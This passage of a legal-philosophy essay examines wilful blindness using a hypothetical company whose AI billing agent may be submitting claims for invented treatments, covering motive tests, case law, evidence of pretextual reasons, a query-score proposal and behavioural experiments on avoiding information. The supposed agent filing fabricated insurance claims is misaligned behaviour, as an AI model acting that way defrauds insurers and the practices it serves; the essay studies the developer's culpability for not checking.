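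On this calculation, the more legal liability a company faces, the less blame it deserves for refusing to look. Sarch's objection about the arsonist's payment applies here too, since wanting to escape liability for wrongdoing seems no more of an excuse than wanting to profit from it. If the calculation leaves out that liability, the limit returns to 0.25 and the company is as culpable as one that knew. That seems the better result, but the calculation doesn't specify which costs to leave out.

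This manager is most clearly to blame under the views that require a motive of escaping liability. The company would be wilfully ignorant by Husak and Callender's definition. If the manager wanted to be able to deny knowledge of a crime, it would also meet Judge Kleinfeld's test in *Heredia* and the Eleventh Circuit's requirement in *Crabtree*. Charlow's stricter definition might not apply if the manager was worried about repaying insurers rather than about prosecution.

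On Hellman's justification account, the refusal is culpable because the company's wish to protect itself doesn't justify leaving insurers at risk. On the lesser-offence view, the company would be punishable under either version of the offence, because it had a well-founded suspicion, refused a reasonable check and wanted to avoid liability.

### What if the developer would have stopped?

Suppose the manager avoided legal notice but would have switched the agent off if the sample had revealed fraud. Luban's distinction between the schemer and the weak person does not fit this manager well, because Luban assumes that a schemer would have gone ahead anyway.

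That is a reasonable assumption about a courier making one trip, but not about a company whose agent has filed claims for a year. Finding fraud would affect the company's liability for past claims as well as its decision about future ones. A manager might sincerely intend to stop if fraud were found, but not want to discover that the company owed millions of dollars. Such a manager has the schemer's motive, but would have stopped on learning of the fraud, as Luban hopes the weak person might.

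Asking what the company would have done with full information therefore supports leniency, but asking why it stayed ignorant does not. Sarch would reject the first question. Yaffe's proof implies that this company is as much to blame as one that knew, if the proof leaves out the liability the company hoped to escape.

The company's willingness to stop deserves some credit, since it shows that the company would not have knowingly cheated insurers. But the credit should be small, because the manager turned down the check so that the company would not have to face the consequences of what it might reveal. Willingness to stop does not help insurers if the company avoids finding out whether it needs to.

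## How can a court tell the stated reason from the real one?

In the billing-agent case as described so far, the manager's memo gives the real reason for refusing the check. In practice, a manager who wanted to avoid legal notice would have a strong incentive to write something else. Citing privacy would sound better to a jury, and it could lead to an acquittal in the Eleventh Circuit, where prosecutors apparently have to prove that the defendant's motive was to avoid liability. The dispute over Meta's research on children is partly about whether privacy was the real reason.

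### Why the memo is weak evidence

A manager who expects a lawsuit will write with a judge in mind, so a memo that cites privacy shows that the manager knew privacy was a good reason to give, but not that it was the reason for the decision not to inspect. An explanation that first appears after a subpoena is even weaker evidence. A court can check the memo's date against emails, meeting notes and the file's edit history, but even a memo written on the day of the decision may leave out what people said in the meeting.

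Sometimes a conversation reveals the motive. Simons describes a securities fraud case, *United States v. Goffer* (2013), in which Goffer told a potential recruit that he was "better off not knowing" where the group's stock tips came from. If the government ever asked, the recruit could say he had no idea. Goffer had joked that his source was a construction worker, and his associate Kimelman added that it was a man fixing a pothole. Kimelman later claimed he hadn't known about the real source, but the federal appeals court in New York held that the jury could consider whether he had avoided finding out.

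Few companies leave such candid evidence, and attorney–client privilege may protect their frankest discussions. American courts generally don't let jurors count a valid claim of privilege against a company. But a company can't normally cite its lawyers' advice in its defence and keep the rest of that advice secret. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), the same New York court held that if a defendant testified that he had thought his conduct was lawful, he could be questioned about his discussions with his lawyers. A manager who says "we thought the law prohibited the check" risks the same questioning, while one who says only "we care about patients" may not.

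### Comparing the reason with the company's conduct

A court can learn more from what the company did in similar situations. Suppose the memo cites privacy, but the billing company's engineers open 1,000 patients' charts a month to make the agent faster. Reviewing another 300 to look for fraud would be no more intrusive. The company might answer that its engineers see only charts with the names removed, but then the reviewers could have used those charts too.

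If the memo gives cost as the reason, the court can check what similar work the company already pays for. Suppose it spends $25,000 a month comparing 500 charts with claims to find treatments that the agent failed to bill. The same reviewers could note any invented treatments at almost no extra cost. If the company pays to find errors that lose its customers money but not errors that make them money, the $15,000 is probably not its real reason for refusing.

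The timing of a ban is also evidence of the reason for it. If the company banned staff from opening charts two years before the first complaint, the ban was not a response to the complaints. A ban that followed them is more suspicious, although the complaints may have first made the company think about who could read charts. Even an early ban isn't conclusive, because a company can design its systems to keep itself ignorant, as Posner thought Aimster had. The court should also ask whether the company made exceptions to the ban when it wanted something from the charts.

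The most informative check is to remove the obstacle the manager complains of. For example, the practices could offer to do the count themselves, or an insurer could offer to pay for it. A manager who still refuses has some other reason. Staff or a regulator can make such an offer while the decision is still open, but a court usually hears the case years later and can only ask whether anyone did.

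An example with invented numbers shows how much this evidence could change a court's belief. Suppose the court begins with a 50% belief that privacy was the real reason. It thinks that 20% of sincere companies would read charts to improve their product, compared with 80% of insincere ones. When it learns that the billing company does so, it should lower its belief to 20%. Suppose the company also banned chart reviews just after the complaints, which 30% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would do. If the two facts are independent, the chance that privacy was the real reason falls to about 8%. That would easily be enough in a civil case, where a plaintiff normally has to show only that a claim is more likely than not to be true. A criminal jury might still have a reasonable doubt.

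Disproving the stated reason also doesn't establish the real one. A manager might cite privacy because admitting the company wanted to save $15,000 would sound mean, and might never have thought about legal notice. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), an employment case, the US Supreme Court held that a court that disbelieves an employer's explanation for dismissing someone may infer discrimination, but doesn't have to. Similarly, a false claim about privacy is evidence that the company was hiding something, but prosecutors would still have to persuade the jury that it was hiding a wish to avoid liability.

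### What if there were several reasons?

Many decisions have more than one reason. A court could ask whether the bad reason was present at all, whether it was the main one, or whether the company would have refused the check without it. These tests can give different answers. Suppose three managers each think the check is worth $50,000 to their company, before counting its drawbacks. Each puts a dollar value on every drawback and refuses the check if the drawbacks total more than $50,000.

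| Manager | Privacy | Cost | Legal notice | Main reason | Decision without the worry about notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | Privacy | Check (drawbacks of $40,000) |
| B | $40,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 | Legal notice | Refuse (drawbacks of $55,000) |
| C | $40,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | Privacy | Refuse (drawbacks of $55,000) |

All three managers fail the test if a wish to avoid notice only has to be present. Only B fails if that wish must be the main reason for not checking, and only A fails if the company must have been willing to check without it. The *Jewell* jury instruction would cover none of the three, because the words "solely and entirely" require that wish to be the only reason.

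Criminal law often treats a bad aim as sufficient even when the person also had an innocent one. Someone who breaks into a house to steal commits burglary even if he also wanted shelter from the snow. But a burglar's aim is wrong in itself, whereas any competent manager thinks about legal consequences, so the same rule would catch almost every company that consulted a lawyer before deciding whether to inspect its model.

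Asking what the company would have done without the bad reason seems better, because it identifies the cases in which that reason kept the company ignorant. But under this test manager B, who cared most about avoiding notice, escapes because there were other reasons to refuse. American employment law offers a compromise. Since 1991, an employee has been able to prove discrimination by showing that race or sex was one motivating factor in a decision, but the employer doesn't have to pay damages if it proves that it would have made the same decision anyway. A legislature could likewise make a company guilty if the wish to avoid notice was a substantial reason for its refusal, and reduce the penalty if the company proved that it would have refused anyway.

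### Whose reason is the company's?

The table treats each company as having one set of priorities. But the billing company's engineers might oppose the check because of privacy, its finance staff because of cost, and its lawyers because the results could put the company on legal notice of a problem. A court would then have to decide whose reason counts.

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes two main approaches to finding a company's state of mind. Under the identification doctrine, which English courts developed, the company's mind is that of the people who direct it. If a senior manager weighed the three teams' advice and decided, the manager's reasons are the company's, and the advice is only evidence of those reasons. The collective knowledge doctrine is more expansive and adds together what different employees know. American federal law usually starts with a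 simpler rule, which holds a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

None of these rules is enough when the person who signs the refusal didn't really make the decision. If a manager approves whatever the lawyers recommend, the manager's sincere belief in privacy doesn't explain the refusal. If a court accepted that belief as the reason, lawyers who wanted to avoid notice of the model's behaviour could have an innocent colleague sign the memo.

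Committee decisions raise a different problem. Suppose the lawyers, engineers and finance staff each have one vote, the majority decides, and all three teams vote against the check for different reasons. Without any one team's objection, the committee would still have refused by two votes to one. If we ask of each reason whether the company would have refused without it, we get the absurd result that no reason explains the refusal.

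A court can ask what would have happened if the company had tried to meet the objections. If the practices had offered to do the count at their own expense, the engineers and finance staff would have had no objection left. If the check would then have gone ahead by two votes to one, avoiding notice was the lawyers' reason but not the company's. If the lawyers could still have blocked it, avoiding notice was the deciding reason.

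A court can combine what a company's employees knew more easily than it can combine their reasons. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank failed to file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, and the federal appeals court in Boston approved that instruction. Without this rule, a company could avoid knowledge by dividing information among its departments.

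By the same reasoning, if one employee of the billing company has read the complaints and another knows that the charts contradict some of the claims, the company may know more than either of them. But three innocent reasons don't add up to a guilty one, and scattered facts don't amount to a refusal to look if nobody put them together and formed a suspicion. Some courts are wary of combining even what employees know. In a 2010 False Claims Act case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government couldn't prove a company's guilty state of mind by combining the innocent knowledge of different employees.

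### The query that nobody ran

Perrier proposes evidence that depends less on anyone's account of their motives. Companies can now search their records in seconds, so if a company suspected a problem and deliberately declined to run an easy, reliable query, its refusal is evidence of wilful blindness. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A compliance officer could search for them almost instantly, but a senior manager forbids any new searches until the next scheduled audit. In another, a data scientist sees signs of a serious side effect in a drug trial, and her manager tells her not to run the simple test that would confirm it.

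The proposal includes a score for each available check. If *t* is the time or other cost the check requires, *T* is a reference amount for that kind of question and *e* is the check's error rate, the score is

(1 − *e*) / (1 + *t*/*T*)

A fast and accurate check scores close to 1. Suppose the billing company's 300-chart sample takes three days and has a 5% error rate. The check scores 0.95/1.1, or about 0.86, if *T* is 30 days, but about 0.48 if *T* is three days. An automated comparison that took an hour and was wrong 1% of the time would score at least 0.97 in both cases. The choice of *T* therefore matters a lot for slower checks but hardly affects the near-instant queries Perrier has in mind.

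The score measures whether a company could easily have found out, which Perrier associates with constructive knowledge, or what a company ought to have known. For wilful blindness, the company must also have been aware that the fact was highly probable and have deliberately chosen not to run the check. The deliberate choice is essential because a large company could run millions of easy queries about its own records, and after a scandal it will be obvious which one it should have run.

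A high score can expose a false claim about cost, since a company wouldn't refuse a one-hour search to save money. It is less useful against a claim about privacy, because a quick search can be very intrusive and the formula has no separate term for intrusiveness. The score could also discourage companies from building good search tools, because better tools would make more of their ignorance look deliberate. Perrier replies that a company with persistently poor tools may be negligent, but negligence is a much less serious accusation than deliberate ignorance. So far, Perrier has tried the method only in a toy simulation with two imaginary firms and 62 invented documents.

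### Why do people avoid finding out?

A court that knows a manager turned down an easy check may still wonder how often people do this to give themselves an excuse. Economists and psychologists have studied this question with an experiment introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One participant chooses between two payments for herself and a stranger. Option A gives her $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gives them $5 each. When participants knew both people's payments, 74% chose option B.

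Other participants knew only their own payments. A coin flip had determined whether the stranger would get $1 from A and $5 from B, or the reverse, and they could click a button to find out which, for free. About half didn't click. Among the participants whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 37% chose the generous option.

Perhaps some people just didn't bother to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore had participants open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The results were similar. The generous share fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% chose not to know, and all of them took the $6. The study had only 54 students, about half of whom made the decisions.

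*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) provides much more evidence, combining 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. In these experiments, 40% of participants avoided the information, and the opportunity to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers, reports that the share of generous choices fell from 55% to 39%.

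The researchers also tried to discover why people stayed ignorant. People who asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received it automatically. The researchers reason that if ignorance came only from laziness or confusion, this difference wouldn't exist, so some people must stay ignorant to protect their self-image. But the difference could also arise because a person who would take the $6 whatever happened to the stranger has no use for the information. She may not ask for it even if she isn't looking for an excuse, and the people who do ask will then be more generous than average.

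Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the motive more directly. In their control condition, the money that would have gone to the person choosing went to another stranger, so she had no selfish choice to excuse by staying ignorant. Many people still didn't look. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler estimated that concern for one's image explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the standard experiment. Other possible explanations include inattention, confusion, laziness and a wish not to have to choose between people.

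If those figures applied to companies, a court that inferred a guilty motive from ignorance alone would usually be wrong. The billing company's manager is in a worse position than most participants, because inattention and confusion don't explain turning down a written proposal that estimates a 70% chance of fraud. Laziness is a poor explanation too, since other people would have done the work.

The experiments are a limited guide to companies in other ways. Participants were anonymous and risked no lawsuit, so the results can't show how often people avoid information because knowing it could make them liable. A manager may want to protect her self-image, but a company doesn't have one in the same sense. In the experiments, one person suspected the harm, decided whether to look and received the money, while in a company these may be three different people. But companies also leave emails,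 budgets and records of earlier decisions, which can be better evidence of motive than a student's single click.

### What observers read into a refusal

Jurors will probably draw conclusions from a developer's refusal to inspect its model, whether or not a judge asks them to. Research reviewed by Kirfel and colleagues suggests that people think someone who chose ignorance already had some idea of the truth. Even children judge that someone who turns down an easy chance to find something out must already know it. Observers also judge the person's character. In one study, they expected wilfully ignorant defendants to steal when given money to divide, but expected unsuspecting ones to share it equally.

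Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023), in *Why blame the ostrich?*, based two experiments on the *Jewell* case, replacing the car with a suitcase. Participants held the defendant's ignorance against him if he had suspected a crime, whether or not his suspicion was reasonable. In another study, the researchers told participants what an ignorant person would have done if he had known the truth. Whether his ignorance was deliberate then had less effect on how much they blamed him. This suggests that people ordinarily blame the wilfully ignorant partly because they guess that such people would have gone ahead even if they had known.

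Such guesses can be reasonable, but they are risky in a trial. If jurors treat a refusal as proof both that the manager strongly suspected fraud and that she deliberately avoided confirming it, one fact satisfies both requirements in *Global-Tech*. Jurors in the billing company's case wouldn't need to guess at the suspicion, because the staff wrote down their estimate. Without such a record, a manager who turned down a routine audit for an ordinary reason could look guilty merely for refusing.

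### Can juries apply the doctrine at all?

Simons thinks the doctrine of wilful blindness is justifiable in principle but too unreliable in practice. He lists eight faults in how American courts use it, drawing on hundreds of recent cases. Judges often don't define knowledge clearly, or fail to tell jurors that recklessness isn't enough. Some treat wilful blindness as an alternative to knowledge, others treat it as evidence of knowledge, and a few switch between the two. One court approved an instruction about "deliberate disregard" of a fact, which sounds much like recklessness.

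Many jury instructions also protect a defendant who was aware of a high probability that a fact was true but actually believed it was false. If "high" means more than 50%, it is hard to see how anyone could be in that position. Appeals courts often find mistakes in these instructions but almost never overturn the convictions, usually because they think there was enough evidence that the defendant knew.

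Clearer jury instructions might not be enough. In studies Simons contributed to, ordinary people could reliably distinguish acting on purpose from acting knowingly, and recklessness from negligence, but not knowledge from recklessness. *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, which reports five studies from 2017, found that what people mean by "knowingly" and "recklessly" can change depending on whether the instructions mention an alternative mental state. Wilful blindness is supposed to fall between knowledge and recklessness, so jurors have to identify a narrow category between two that people already confuse.

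Simons also worries about who the doctrine sends to prison. Prosecutors frequently use it in drug cases, which disproportionately target Black and Latino defendants, even though supporters often defend it as a way to reach white-collar offenders. He concludes that courts should stop using it until research shows that jurors can apply a precise version fairly. If precedent prevents that, they should at least adopt one of the narrower versions that require a culpable motive. He concedes that all legal concepts are imperfect, and that without the doctrine judges might quietly stretch the meaning of "knowledge" instead. But he thinks a rule that makes more people guilty of serious crimes needs better evidence that it works.

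This criticism is a stronger objection to the doctrine as a whole than to motive tests. None of the eight faults is specific to motive, and the confusion between knowledge and recklessness would be just as serious under the *Heredia* majority's rule, which has no motive test. A motive test might even help, because jurors would have to judge a person's purpose, which people seem to recognise more reliably. That is only a guess, since jurors in those studies weren't asked to work out why somebody had stayed ignorant, or to decide whether a reason was honest or a pretext.

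A motive test could also worsen the unfairness that troubles Simons. A courier like Jewell has no privacy policy, budget or legal department, so a jury can easily conclude that he didn't look because he wanted to be able to deny knowledge. A company can produce a respectable reason for almost any refusal to inspect and pay lawyers to defend it. If courts require a bad motive but don't check the company's stated reasons against its conduct, they will protect the defendants who are best at documenting respectable reasons.
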